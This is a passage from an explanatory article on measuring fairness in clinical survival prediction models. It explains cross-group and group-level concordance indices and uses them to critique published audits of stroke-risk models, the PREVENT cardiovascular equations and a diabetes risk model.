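With so few patients, this result is weak evidence about whether the model is fair. The confidence interval for all the Chicago patients extends 0.05 either way. If the two groups were equal in size, the interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.10 either way, and it would be wider if one group were smaller. The data are therefore compatible with either no gap or a gap of 0.15. Prelaj and colleagues call for further validation at each site before hospitals use the model.

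*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* is a larger audit with more precise estimates. It reports C-statistics of 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for white patients. The term "C-statistic" covers both the AUC and the C-index. The confidence intervals imply that the difference of 0.023 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so a large gap is unlikely.

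Like a within-group AUC, however, a within-group C-index leaves out every pair with one patient from each group. In the eight-patient example, it is 1 in both groups, whether or not B3 is censored. The cardiovascular study also checked calibration and found that the number of events matched the number predicted in both racial groups. This check would probably have revealed a shift like the one in the example.

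### Injecting bias into 29 datasets

The best evidence on how the within-group gap behaves comes from an experiment by Sonabend and colleagues on 29 survival datasets. They split each dataset at random into two halves, treated one as the disadvantaged group, and shuffled or removed data for an increasing share of its patients, from 0 to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

At each step, they trained and tested random survival forests, which combine many decision trees, separately in each half. They used three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the patients and testing on the remaining third, so that each third was used for testing once. They repeated the procedure ten times with new random splits and averaged the gaps.

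The table gives the slope of a straight line through the results for each of the eight measures. A slope of 0.129 means the gap grows by about 0.013 for every additional 10% of patients affected.

| Measure | What it assesses | Slope when shuffling | Slope when removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell's C | Ranking | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Uno's C | Ranking | 0.124 | 0.078 |
| Brier score, weighted for censoring | Overall accuracy | 0.078 | 0.066 |
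| Log loss, weighted for censoring | Overall accuracy | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| Log-likelihood, weighted for censoring | Overall accuracy | 0.001* | 0.083 |
| Log-likelihood for censored data | Overall accuracy | 0.009* | 0.088 |
| Observed events divided by predicted events | Calibration | 0.011 | 0.197 |
| D-calibration (spread of predicted probabilities) | Calibration | 0.487* | 0.646* |

\* Not statistically significant.

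The measures use different scales, so a steeper slope does not by itself mean a better measure. D-calibration has the largest slopes, but its results varied too much to be significant.

Before any shuffling, the gap in Harrell's C between the two random halves was 0.034, which was due to chance. The gap rose to 0.046 with 20% of patients shuffled and to 0.138 with 90% shuffled. These are averages over all 29 datasets, and the pattern in any one dataset would be less regular. An auditor who finds a gap of 0.04 in one hospital therefore needs a confidence interval before treating it as a sign of bias.

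Removing patients from the disadvantaged group had little effect at first. The gap in Harrell's C was 0.032 with nobody removed, 0.040 with half the group removed and 0.116 with 90% removed. Some of this rise may be chance, because the researchers tested the model on the patients who remained. A C-index calculated from a tenth of the group varies more, which increases the average absolute gap even if the model ranks those patients just as well.

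Both kinds of damage reduced accuracy within the group, so these results don't show that the gap detects unfairness in general. Each half also had its own models, so no model ranked a patient from one half against a patient from the other.

Censoring may still matter in an audit, even though Harrell's C and Uno's C agree closely. Real groups may differ in how often patients move away, change insurer or stop attending appointments, whereas random halves of a dataset have the same pattern of follow-up on average.

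## Cross-group concordance index: ranking survival between two groups

Wang and colleagues designed the cross-group concordance index (xCI) to cover pairs of patients from different groups, which a C-index computed within each group leaves out. It is the counterpart, for survival times, of the cross-group AUC used for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Definition and summaries

Let S be a risk score, so that a higher score means an earlier expected event, and let T be the time until the event. For groups a and b,

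xCI(a, b) = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in a, j in b).

The cross-group concordance index is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient in group a than to a patient in group b, given that the patient in group a has the event first. Analysts estimate it as the share of such comparable pairs that are concordant, with weights to correct for censoring. If a and b are the same group, it equals the C-index within that group.

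In the xCI, the group with the earlier event comes first, whereas in pairwise accuracy the group with the longer outcome comes first. So if the researchers observe every death, xCI(A, B) is the same as A(B over A).

Suppose again that the figures for the eight patients are months of survival and that all eight deaths are on record. Then xCI(A, B) is 3/9, or 0.33, and xCI(B, A) is 7/7, or 1. Wang and colleagues summarize such figures in several ways:

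- The within-group gap is xCI(a, a) − xCI(b, b). Here it is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.
- The directional gap is xCI(a, b) − xCI(b, a). Here it is 0.33 − 1.00 = −0.67.
- The minimum xCI is the lowest figure over all pairs of groups, including each group paired with itself. Here it is 0.33.

The minimum is mainly for audits with many groups. Four groups have 16 xCIs, and Wang and colleagues count 72 differences between them, 6 between within-group xCIs and 66 between cross-group xCIs. The minimum can also reveal that a model scores patients at random, which the gaps cannot. But the lowest of 16 xCIs may well come from two small groups with few events, where chance alone can produce a low value. An auditor who reports the minimum should also report how many events it is based on.

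### The C-index as a weighted average

The C-index for all patients is a weighted average of the xCIs. In every comparable pair, one patient has the earlier event, and each patient belongs to exactly one group, so each pair falls into exactly one block (a, b). Let n(a, b) be the number of comparable pairs in the block and c(a, b) the number of concordant ones. Adding up the blocks gives the totals n and c. Since c(a, b) = n(a, b) × xCI(a, b) by definition,

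C = c / n = Σₐ Σ_b [n(a, b) / n] × xCI(a, b).

The weights add up to 1, so the C-index lies between the lowest and highest xCI. If the analyst corrects for censoring, sums of censoring weights replace the counts, and the result still holds as long as the overall C-index uses the same censoring weights. It fails if a patient can belong to two groups, for example if the records allow more than one ethnicity.

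| Died first | Lived longer | Comparable pairs | Weight | xCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in A | Patient in A | 6 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Patient in B | Patient in B | 6 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Patient in A | Patient in B | 9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Patient in B | Patient in A | 7 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The weighted average is 0.79, or 22 of 28, as before.

The overall AUC decomposes similarly, but its weights depend only on the number of patients with and without the outcome in each group. The C-index weights also depend on how early events occur in each group. If patients in group B usually outlive patients in group A, the patient from B dies first in few cross-group pairs, so xCI(B, A) gets little weight in the overall C-index.

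Suppose the two groups are the same size and the patient in A dies first in 90% of cross-group pairs. With no censoring, pairs within A and pairs within B each make up 25% of the total, cross-group pairs in which the patient in A dies first make up 45%, and those in which the patient in B dies first make up 5%. If the model correctly orders 30% of the pairs in which the patient in B dies first and 80% of the rest, the overall C-index is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.775. A model that correctly ordered 80% of every kind of pair would score 0.80. Most readers would overlook a difference of 0.025, even though it comes from misranking the members of group B who die early and most need to be ranked near the front.

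Censoring can shrink a weight further. If most patients in group B drop out after a year, the data contain few later deaths in B, and therefore few pairs in which the patient in B is known to have died first.

The weights don't depend on the predictions. Two models tested on the same patients have the same weights, so any difference between their C-indexes comes from the xCIs.

### Who loses from a gap

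Wang and colleagues read a low xCI(a, b) as a disadvantage for group a. It means that the model often ranks a patient in a who will have the event below someone in b who will have it later or not at all. If a clinic gives preventive care to the patients with the highest scores, people in a who need it soon will miss out more often. As with the xAUC, a low value is instead an advantage for group a if a high score leads to something unwelcome.

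Wang and colleagues base this view of fairness on two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The first, fair equality of opportunity, is that people should have equal chances to succeed whatever their background. They interpret this to mean that patients with similar medical need should have a similar chance of being prioritized correctly. The second, the difference principle, is that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the sickest patients should come first.

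The first principle fits the directional gap fairly well. The second fits less well, because Rawls was concerned with people who have the worst prospects in life, and they are not necessarily the sickest patients in a clinic. The xCI also gives no extra weight to the sickest patients, since a pair whose first death comes in the first month counts as much as one whose first death comes in the tenth year. The minimum xCI is closer to the second principle because it is based on the comparison where the model performs worst.

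Wang and colleagues also class the xCI as a measure of separation, because it compares patients' scores given their outcomes. The link to separation is looser than it is for a yes-or-no outcome, because separation compares patients with the same outcome and each xCI pools pairs with many different survival times. A model could rank women who die in the first year too low and women who die in the fifth year too high, and the errors could cancel out in the xCI.

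### Deaths in a Minnesota county

Their first test uses a public dataset on a blood test for free light chains, fragments of antibodies. Keya and colleagues used the same data to compare average risk scores between age groups. According to R Documentation's *Assay of serum free light chain for 7874 subjects*, the dataset is a random half of a larger study of people aged 50 and over in Olmsted County, Minnesota, drawn to preserve the mix of ages and sexes. In scikit-survival's *sksurv.datasets.load_flchain*, 2,169 subjects (27.5%) died, so nearly three quarters of the survival times are censored.

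Wang and colleagues trained Cox models to predict death and calculated the xCIs between men and women, weighting for censoring. One model included sex as a predictor, and another left it out. Two more included sex but penalized large coefficients. The ridge penalty barely changed the gap between the xCIs, while the lasso penalty, which can shrink a coefficient to zero, reduced it.

They then repeated the analysis on altered data. For every woman, they added 1 to the blood marker kappa and subtracted 1 from the other marker, lambda, so that the markers partly revealed a person's sex.

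| Model | Within men | Within women | Man died first | Woman died first | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | | | | | |
| Cox with sex | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Lasso with sex | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.493 | 0.264 |
| Cox without sex | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 | 0.013 |
| Altered data | | | | | |
| Cox with sex | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
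| Cox without sex | 0.596 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.310 |

With sex in the model, the xCI was 0.426, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. In most pairs where a woman died before a man, the model gave the man the higher risk. An auditor who compared only the within-group figures would have concluded that the model worked better for women than for men.

Leaving out sex almost eliminated the gap and barely changed the ranking within each sex. The sex term adds the same amount to every man's score, so it shifts men's scores relative to women's without changing the order among men. Removing the term raised the xCI by 0.20 for women who died before men and lowered it by 0.16 for men who died before women. Overall, the model without sex ranks men and women against each other better unless the man died first in more than about 55% of the cross-group pairs.

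In the altered data, leaving out sex no longer worked, because the model could infer sex from the markers. Wang and colleagues offer this result as evidence against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it is never given the protected attribute. The alteration did not affect the model that included sex, because a change in the weight for sex can cancel a constant shift in the markers. Wang and colleagues describe the new gap as the largest of the four models, but in their results the Cox and ridge models with sex have larger gaps, at 0.378.

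With over 2,000 deaths, chance can't explain a gap of this size. But these models are weak, with within-group C-indexes between 0.60 and 0.67. The Cox model that Keya and colleagues trained on the same people, before they added any fairness penalty, had a C-index of 0.803. A sex term moves people further up or down the ranking when the rest of the score varies little, so a stronger model might well have a smaller gap. The alteration is also artificial. It shows that other predictors can stand in for sex, but not how much they do so in practice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the xCI behaves than of how survival models rank women.

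### Stroke risk in Black and white Americans

The second test concerns the risk of a stroke within ten years. Wang and colleagues pooled three long-running US studies of heart disease, the Framingham Offspring study, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC). The data were already in a common format. *Predictive accuracy of stroke risk prediction models* combined these three studies with a fourth, for a total of 62,482 Black and white participants aged 45 and over who had not had a stroke.

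Wang and colleagues trained a Cox model, a random survival forest, and an accelerated failure time model, which predicts survival time directly instead of a hazard.

| Model | Within Black participants | Within white participants | Black participant first | White participant first | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 | 0.213 |
| Random survival forest | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.829 | 0.602 | 0.227 |
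| Accelerated failure time | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.570 | 0.176 |

The within-group figures suggest that the models are slightly worse for Black participants. The cross-group figures suggest that white participants would be disadvantaged if a clinic offered preventive care in order of predicted risk. In pairs of one Black and one white participant, the Cox model gave the person who had the earlier stroke the lower risk ranking 38% of the time when that person was white and 17% of the time when that person was Black.

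The accelerated failure time model has the smallest directional and within-group gaps, but also the lowest value in every column. Choosing a model by its gaps alone would therefore select the one that ranks everyone worst. Choosing by the highest minimum xCI would correctly select the Cox model.

The type of model made little difference to the gap, but the training method can change it. *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction* (Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same three studies and trained some models to make more similar predictions for Black and white participants. This improved ranking between the two groups but worsened calibration within each group.

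### The PREVENT equations

Wang and colleagues trained the models in the first two tests themselves. In their third test, they examine equations that doctors already use, the American Heart Association's Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events (PREVENT). The equations estimate the chance that a person aged 30 to 79 with no known cardiovascular disease will develop it within ten years. Total cardiovascular disease means either heart failure or atherosclerotic disease, which results from fatty deposits in the arteries, and each of the two also has its own equation.

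Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, derived the PREVENT equations from 25 datasets with 3.3 million people and tested them on 21 other datasets with another 3.3 million. The main predictors are age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, kidney function, and use of blood pressure or cholesterol medicine. There are separate equations for women and men, and none of them use race.

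In the tests, the median C-index was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. The equations were also well calibrated. The slope of observed against predicted risk, ideally 1, was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men.

Men usually have a higher predicted risk than women of the same age. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the predictions for a woman and a man with average risk factors. The man reaches a ten-year risk of 7.5% at age 63 and the woman at 68.

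Each sex has its own equation, so a C-index computed within one sex tests only that sex's equation. It doesn't test whether the two equations give comparable risks, which a clinic needs if it puts women and men on one list. Wang and colleagues tested comparability with about 20,000 patients from Truveta, which collects health records from hospitals and clinics across the US.

| Outcome | Within men | Within women | Man first | Woman first | Directional gap |
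|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cardiovascular disease | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.060 |
| Atherosclerotic disease | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 | 0.092 |
| Heart failure | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 | 0.039 |

The equations rank women against other women more accurately than they rank men against other men, as Khan and colleagues also found. But when a woman is compared with a man, the equations are more likely to wrongly give the lower risk to the person who will fall ill first if that person is the woman. For total cardiovascular disease, this error occurs in 24.5% of pairs in which the woman falls ill first and 18.5% of pairs in which the man does.

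Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PREVENT has no substantial disparity in cross-group ranking, because the directional gap is smaller than the within-group gap. This argument is weak, since poor ranking among men does not help a woman who is waiting behind a man. The gap for atherosclerotic disease is also about as large as the gap between white and other patients in the eICU intensive-care data, which Cui and colleagues considered an obvious disparity.

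An auditor who checked only the minimum xCI would have missed the problem. For both total cardiovascular disease and atherosclerotic disease, the lowest value is the one within men, so the minimum does not show how women rank against men.

The study gives no confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues, in their work on group-level measures, used a larger sample from the same platform, in which 2.8% of patients developed cardiovascular disease. At that rate, about 560 of the 20,000 patients in this study would have had an event, which makes a directional gap uncertain by roughly 0.03 either way. The gap for total cardiovascular disease is therefore probably real but could be 50% smaller or larger than reported, and the gap for heart failure might be close to zero.

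### Larger gaps by race, education and insurance

PREVENT's largest gaps may be between groups defined by something other than sex. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from an overlapping team, used Truveta records of 554,675 adults, about 1.8% of whom developed atherosclerotic disease. It reports the xCIs in both directions for the groups that differed most.

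| Groups compared | The two xCIs | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| White and Asian | 0.849 and 0.679 | 0.170 |
| With and without a college education | 0.645 and 0.935 | 0.290 |
| Private and public insurance | 0.578 and 0.859 | 0.281 |

The abstract doesn't specify which figure belongs to which direction, so a clinic could not tell which group is at a disadvantage. It concludes that PREVENT is fair across these groups and suitable for practical use. Most of the other groups did have similar figures, and calibration was mostly consistent. But the gaps for education and insurance are larger than the 0.213 gap in the stroke data, which Wang and colleagues call a notable disparity. Researchers have not agreed on how large a gap must be to count as unfair, and much the same team has judged a larger gap more leniently than a smaller one.

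Retraining the equations with social factors among the predictors had little effect on overall ranking or calibration.

### When a lower place helps the patient

A patient can also benefit when a model correctly places them behind someone else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors decide who should have a colonoscopy to look for colon cancer. If the model correctly ranks a patient in group a ahead of one in group b, the first gets an early diagnosis and the second avoids an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. Both groups therefore gain from a high xCI(a, b). Wang and colleagues express what group a gains from the model as a utility,

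U(a) = α × xCI(a, b) + β × xCI(b, a),

where α is the value of a correct place in front and β the value of a correct place behind. Subtracting the same expression for group b gives

U(a) − U(b) = (α − β) × [xCI(a, b) − xCI(b, a)].

So if both kinds of correct placement are worth the same, two groups always have equal utility, however large the directional gap. In the eight-patient example, with α and β equal to 1, both groups have a utility of 1.33. If a correct place in front is worth three times as much as the other kind, the utility is 2.00 for group A and 3.33 for group B. A directional gap is therefore unfair only to the extent that one kind of correct placement matters more than the other. For a scarce treatment that does little harm, β is close to zero and the whole gap counts as unfair. Wang and colleagues don't propose values for α and β, so a hospital would have to justify its own.

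Their version for more than two groups contains an error. It adds up xCI(a, b) over all other groups b and equates the sum with the probability that the model correctly ranks a patient in a ahead of a patient from any other group. But a sum of probabilities can exceed 1. Suppose the model correctly orders 240 of the 300 pairs in which a patient in A dies before a patient in B, and 60 of the 100 pairs in which a patient in A dies before a patient in a third group, C. The xCIs are 0.80 and 0.60, which add up to 1.40, while the actual probability is 300/400, or 0.75.

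To get the probability, an analyst has to weight each xCI by its share of the comparable pairs, as in the decomposition of the C-index. A simple average would give 0.70, because it gives the smaller set of pairs the same weight as the larger one. The unweighted sum can still be used to compare groups, since each group's sum has the same number of terms. But a group's utility then depends as much on how the model ranks it against a tiny group as on how the model ranks it against the majority.

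### Scarce places and open services

Wang and colleagues consider the xCI most useful where patients compete for care, as in referral queues, waiting lists and treatment rationing. Where a cheap preventive service is open to everyone eligible, they expect calibration, error rates at the cut-off and clinical benefit to matter more than how patients in different groups rank against each other.

By this standard, order matters less in the main use of PREVENT. Doctors compare each patient's predicted risk with a fixed threshold, so one person's prescription doesn't depend on another's. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of a guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats, advises that doctors can consider cholesterol-lowering treatment at a ten-year risk of 3% to under 5% and should consider it at 5% to under 10%. For blood pressure, a 2025 guideline recommends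 starting medicine at a risk of 7.5%, according to Krishnan and colleagues. If the equation wrongly ranks a woman with a predicted risk of 12% behind a man with 15%, both are still above the 7.5% threshold.

Under such a rule, women are at a disadvantage if the equation underestimates their risk near the threshold. An auditor can check this by comparing predicted and observed risk among women with predictions of around 3%, 5% or 7.5%. The directional gap would matter if a health system had room for only a thousand people in a prevention programme and invited those with the highest predicted risk.

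## One concordance figure per group

The cross-group concordance index (xCI) produces k² figures for k groups, or 36 for six groups. The concordance fraction and the group-level concordance index (gCI) produce a single figure for each group by pooling all the comparisons that involve its members. A single figure is easier to read, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

### Concordance fraction and concordance imparity

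Zhang and Weiss (2022), in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, define a group's concordance fraction as the share of correct orderings over all comparisons that its members make with anyone. Concordance imparity is the largest difference in this share between any two groups, so lower is fairer. An analyst calculates them in these steps:

1. Take a patient i and compare i with every other patient j, whichever group j belongs to.
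2. Skip j if the data do not show who had the event first. This happens if the patient with the shorter observed time is censored, or if both are censored at the same time.
3. Otherwise, add 1 to P(g), the number of comparisons for patient i's group g.
4. If the patient who had the event first has the higher risk score, add 1 to C(g), the number of correct orderings. If the scores are tied, add 0.5.
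5. After repeating this for every patient, calculate the concordance fraction, CF(g) = C(g) / P(g).
6. Calculate the concordance imparity, max |CF(g) − CF(h)| over all pairs of groups g and h.

Different rules apply when two patients have equal observed times. If both had the event, the comparison counts as 1 if their scores are tied and 0.5 otherwise. If one had the event and the other is censored, it counts as 1 if the patient with the event has the higher score and 0.5 otherwise. A model that scored patients at random would average 0.75 on this second kind of comparison instead of 0.5. The concordance fraction therefore depends on how coarsely a hospital records time.

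For a continuous attribute such as age, Zhang and Weiss choose a cut-off that gives a large difference in survival and a low imparity. That makes sense when training a fair model, but in an audit it would tend to select an age at which the gap looks small.

Suppose again that the figures for the eight patients are months of survival and that all the deaths are recorded. Each patient in group A is compared with the other 7, for a total of 28 comparisons. The six pairs within A are counted twice, once for each member, and the model orders them all correctly. The 16 cross-group pairs are counted once, and the model orders 10 of them correctly. The concordance fraction in A is therefore (12 + 10) / 28, or 0.79. Group B has the same counts, so the imparity is zero, even though xCI(A, B) is 3/9 and xCI(B, A) is 7/7.

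*Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (Zhang and Weiss, 2021) gives both an algorithm and a formula for the concordance fraction. Analysts should follow the algorithm, because the formula leaves out which patient had the event first. Taken literally, the formula gives the share of comparisons in which a group's members have the higher risk score, which is 9/28 in group A and 19/28 in group B.

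To check the effect of censoring, the same paper suggests recalculating the imparity twice, first assuming that every censored patient had the event on leaving the study, and then that none ever had it. Suppose B3 moved away in month 6.

| Assumption about B3 | CF(A) | CF(B) | Imparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (censored) | 21/26 | 19/24 | 0.02 |
| Died on leaving | 23/28 | 23/28 | 0.00 |
| Never died | 21/28 | 19/28 | 0.07 |

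The true imparity could be even larger if the censored patients in one group died soon after leaving and those in the other lived for many years, so these results are not limits on it.

### The group-level concordance index

Wang and colleagues proposed the group-level concordance index in August 2026. It is the C-index over all comparable pairs with at least one member in the group:

gCI(g) = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, i in g or j in g).

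The group-level AUC (gAUC) is the same probability for a yes-or-no outcome, where patient i has the outcome and patient j does not. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* uses the gCI but calls it the "cross-group C-index", which readers could easily confuse with the xCI.

Apart from the handling of ties, gCI and the concordance fraction differ only in how they weight pairs. Let n_in be the number of comparable pairs with both members in the group and n_out the number with exactly one, and let c_in and c_out be the numbers that the model orders correctly. Then

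gCI(g) = (c_in + c_out) / (n_in + n_out),

CF(g) = (2c_in + c_out) / (2n_in + n_out).

Each within-group pair counts twice in the concordance fraction, once for each member. In the example, both groups have a gCI of (6 + 10) / (6 + 16) = 16/22, or 0.73.

The difference in weights can be large. In a big dataset without censoring, within-group pairs have a weight of p in the concordance fraction and p / (2 − p) in gCI, where p is the group's share of all patients.

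| Group's share of patients | Within-group weight in concordance fraction | Within-group weight in gCI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

The concordance fraction is easier to interpret. It is the probability that a randomly chosen comparison between a group member and another patient is ordered correctly. The average of the groups' concordance fractions, weighted by their numbers of comparisons, equals the C-index for all patients because every comparable pair is counted exactly twice. The overall C-index therefore lies between the lowest and highest concordance fractions.

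This does not hold for gCI, which counts each cross-group pair twice, once for each group, but each within-group pair only once. In the example, gCI is 0.73 in both groups, while the overall C-index is 0.79. A reader who compared each group with the overall figure would conclude that the model is worse than average for both groups.

### Comparisons with everyone

Zhang and Weiss state that they calculate concordance imparity by comparing each patient with all the others, inside and outside the group. In their work on the xCI, Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the largest difference between group-specific C-indexes and say that it shows whether a model separates risk equally well within each group.

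The two readings can give different results. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of patients, and the model correctly orders 80% of the pairs within each group but only 70% of the pairs between groups. The within-group gap is zero, but the minority's concordance fraction is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.71, because 90% of its comparisons are with the majority. The majority's fraction is 0.79, so the imparity is 0.08.

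Zhang and Weiss's results may have added to the confusion. On SUPPORT, a dataset of 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients, they report an imparity of 0.201 between men and women for an ordinary survival forest. This equals the difference between the values they label as C-indexes, 0.802 for men and 0.601 for women. If these were concordance fractions and the two groups were similar in size, the within-group C-indexes would have to differ by about 0.40, which seems unlikely. The experiments may therefore have used within-group C-indexes despite the definition.

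### What a single figure hides

When there are two groups, every pair with one patient from each counts toward both groups' concordance figures. Ranking such a pair in the wrong order therefore lowers both figures, whichever patient the error harms. The same is true of symmetric accuracy for lengths of stay.

If the two groups are also the same size and have similar numbers of comparable pairs, the cross-group pairs cancel out of the comparison. The imparity is then about half the gap between the within-group C-indexes, and the gap in gCI is about a third of that same within-group gap. An auditor would learn more by reporting the two within-group C-indexes and the two xCIs, only four figures in total.

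If the groups differ in size, cross-group errors create a gap between their concordance figures, but the gap doesn't show which group is disadvantaged. In the example with a 10% minority, the minority's concordance fraction is 0.71 whether the model ranks its members too low or too high. If a clinic treated patients in order of predicted risk, the same figure could mean that minority patients wait behind healthier people or that they go ahead of sicker ones.

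Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gCI does not account for which patient had the event first, but count this as an advantage because it simplifies the result. Their argument is strongest when there are many groups. A hospital choosing among ten models for six groups would have to read 360 xCIs, but only 60 gCIs. If a model's scores are shifted for one of the six groups, the shift distorts the ranking of all that group's cross-group pairs, but not of most pairs involving the other groups. The shifted group's gCI will probably stand out, and the auditor can then check its xCIs to find the direction of the shift. Wang and colleagues caution that gCI is very uncertain for a small group, even in a large dataset.

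An auditor could also report two figures per group, one for pairs in which the group's member had the event first and one for pairs in which that member had it later. These figures correspond to the row and column averages for lengths of stay, which did reveal the problem in the eight-patient example. Six groups would need 12 figures instead of 36.

### PREVENT by insurance, ethnicity and race

Wang and colleagues applied the group-level measures to the PREVENT equation for atherosclerotic disease. Their data came from Truveta and covered 554,675 adults, 1.8% of whom developed the disease. They calculated the results on a test set of 166,088 people, with an average age of 54 and an average follow-up of 7.1 years.

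The clearest difference was by insurance. The within-group C-index was 0.683 for people with public insurance and 0.787 for people with private insurance, a gap of 0.104. The gCIs were 0.630 and 0.816, a gap of 0.186. Wang and colleagues conclude that cross-group comparisons show a substantially larger disparity.

Repeating the analysis with the disease as a yes-or-no outcome barely changed the within-group figures, but several group-level figures moved a long way in the opposite direction.

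| Group | C-index within group | AUC within group | gCI | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.676 | 0.630 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.841 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.785 | 0.840 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.789 |

PREVENT ranks Asian patients more accurately than Black or white patients by gCI, but less accurately by gAUC. The same reversal occurs when Hispanic patients are compared with non-Hispanic patients.

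### Why the two measures should nearly agree

When events are this rare, gCI and gAUC use mostly the same pairs. The test set contains 2,934 people with the disease and 163,154 without it, which makes about 479 million pairs for the AUC. The C-index differs in two ways:

- It adds pairs in which both people developed the disease. There are at most 4.3 million of these, too few to make much difference.
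- It drops pairs in which the person without the disease left the study before the other person fell ill.

The dropped pairs are unlikely to explain the results. They could lower the figure for public insurance from 0.825 to 0.630 only if roughly half of the pairs were dropped and the model had ordered nearly all of those correctly. With an average follow-up of seven years, most people without the disease should still have been under observation when the others fell ill. Dropping pairs also made almost no difference within groups.

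Chance is not a good explanation either. If people with public insurance developed the disease at the average rate, the test set had about 390 cases among them, and each figure would be uncertain by roughly 0.03.

The xCIs may help explain the gCI and gAUC figures. The conference abstract by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) covers a Truveta cohort of exactly the same size and gives xCIs of 0.578 and 0.859 between private and public insurance. The gCI for public insurance is close to the lower figure and the gAUC is close to the higher. For white and Asian patients, the xCIs are 0.849 and 0.679. Here the gCI for Asian patients is close to the higher figure and the gAUC is close to the lower.

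Most of the cross-group pairs seem to have run in one direction in the first analysis and in the other direction in the second. But the balance depends mainly on how many people in each group developed the disease, and those numbers were the same in both analyses. One possible cause is an error in one of the analyses, such as swapping the two groups' labels when combining their figures.

Wang and colleagues call the gAUC results a "related but not identical pattern" but do not explain the reversal. They say their supplement covers the mathematical properties of the measures, including how they relate to the xCI and xAUC and what happens when groups differ in size. Unequal group sizes would affect gCI and gAUC in much the same way, so they cannot explain the reversal. The code is public, and researchers with a Truveta agreement could rerun both analyses.

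Until someone does, a clinic cannot tell from the group-level figures whether PREVENT ranks Hispanic, Asian or publicly insured patients better or worse than it ranks others. The within-group result for public insurance is more trustworthy because it was about 0.68 in both analyses.

### A new model for patients with diabetes

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, used the concordance fraction and concordance imparity to compare PREVENT with their own model, which predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes will have a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure within three years. They used records of 23,795 people from All of Us, a US research programme, and kept 4,759 for testing. They describe the concordance fraction correctly, noting that a C-index computed within a group leaves out comparisons with people outside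 it.

PREVENT is for people with no earlier cardiovascular disease, so Yang and colleagues tested both models on everyone and then on that group alone. The last five columns of the table give concordance fractions.

| People tested | Model | Overall C-index | Women | Men | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | New model | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.813 |
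| Everyone | PREVENT | 0.485 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.559 |
| No earlier disease | New model | 0.646 | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| No earlier disease | PREVENT | 0.465 | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.600 | 0.572 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their model is more accurate and fairer than PREVENT. Among everyone tested, its imparity was 0.006 by sex and 0.031 by race and ethnicity, compared with 0.019 and 0.041 for PREVENT. But among people without earlier disease, for whom PREVENT was designed, PREVENT had the lower imparity, at 0.002 against 0.006 by sex and 0.058 against 0.065 by race and ethnicity. The study reports no confidence intervals for these differences, and with about 3,650 people in this test, they could easily be due to chance.

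A low imparity would not be much of an achievement for PREVENT, because random scores would also give an imparity close to zero. The imparity by sex mostly compares men with women, since fewer than 3% of the people tested were not recorded as male or female. It could therefore be tiny even if the model often ranked women behind healthier men.

The figures for PREVENT are also inconsistent. Its overall C-index of 0.485 should lie between its lowest and highest concordance fractions, but it is below all of them. The small groups left out of the table cannot account for this. Even if PREVENT had wrongly ordered every comparison counted for people recorded as neither male nor female, the overall figure would be about 0.55.

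The article does not explain the difference. The results for the new model are consistent, so the cause is probably specific to PREVENT's scores. For example, many of them might be tied. If the concordance fraction gave ties half credit and the C-index gave them none, ties in about one pair in six would produce the difference. A C-index below 0.5 is also surprising, because it means that PREVENT ranked people worse than guessing would, whereas Khan and colleagues found that it ranked both sexes fairly well.

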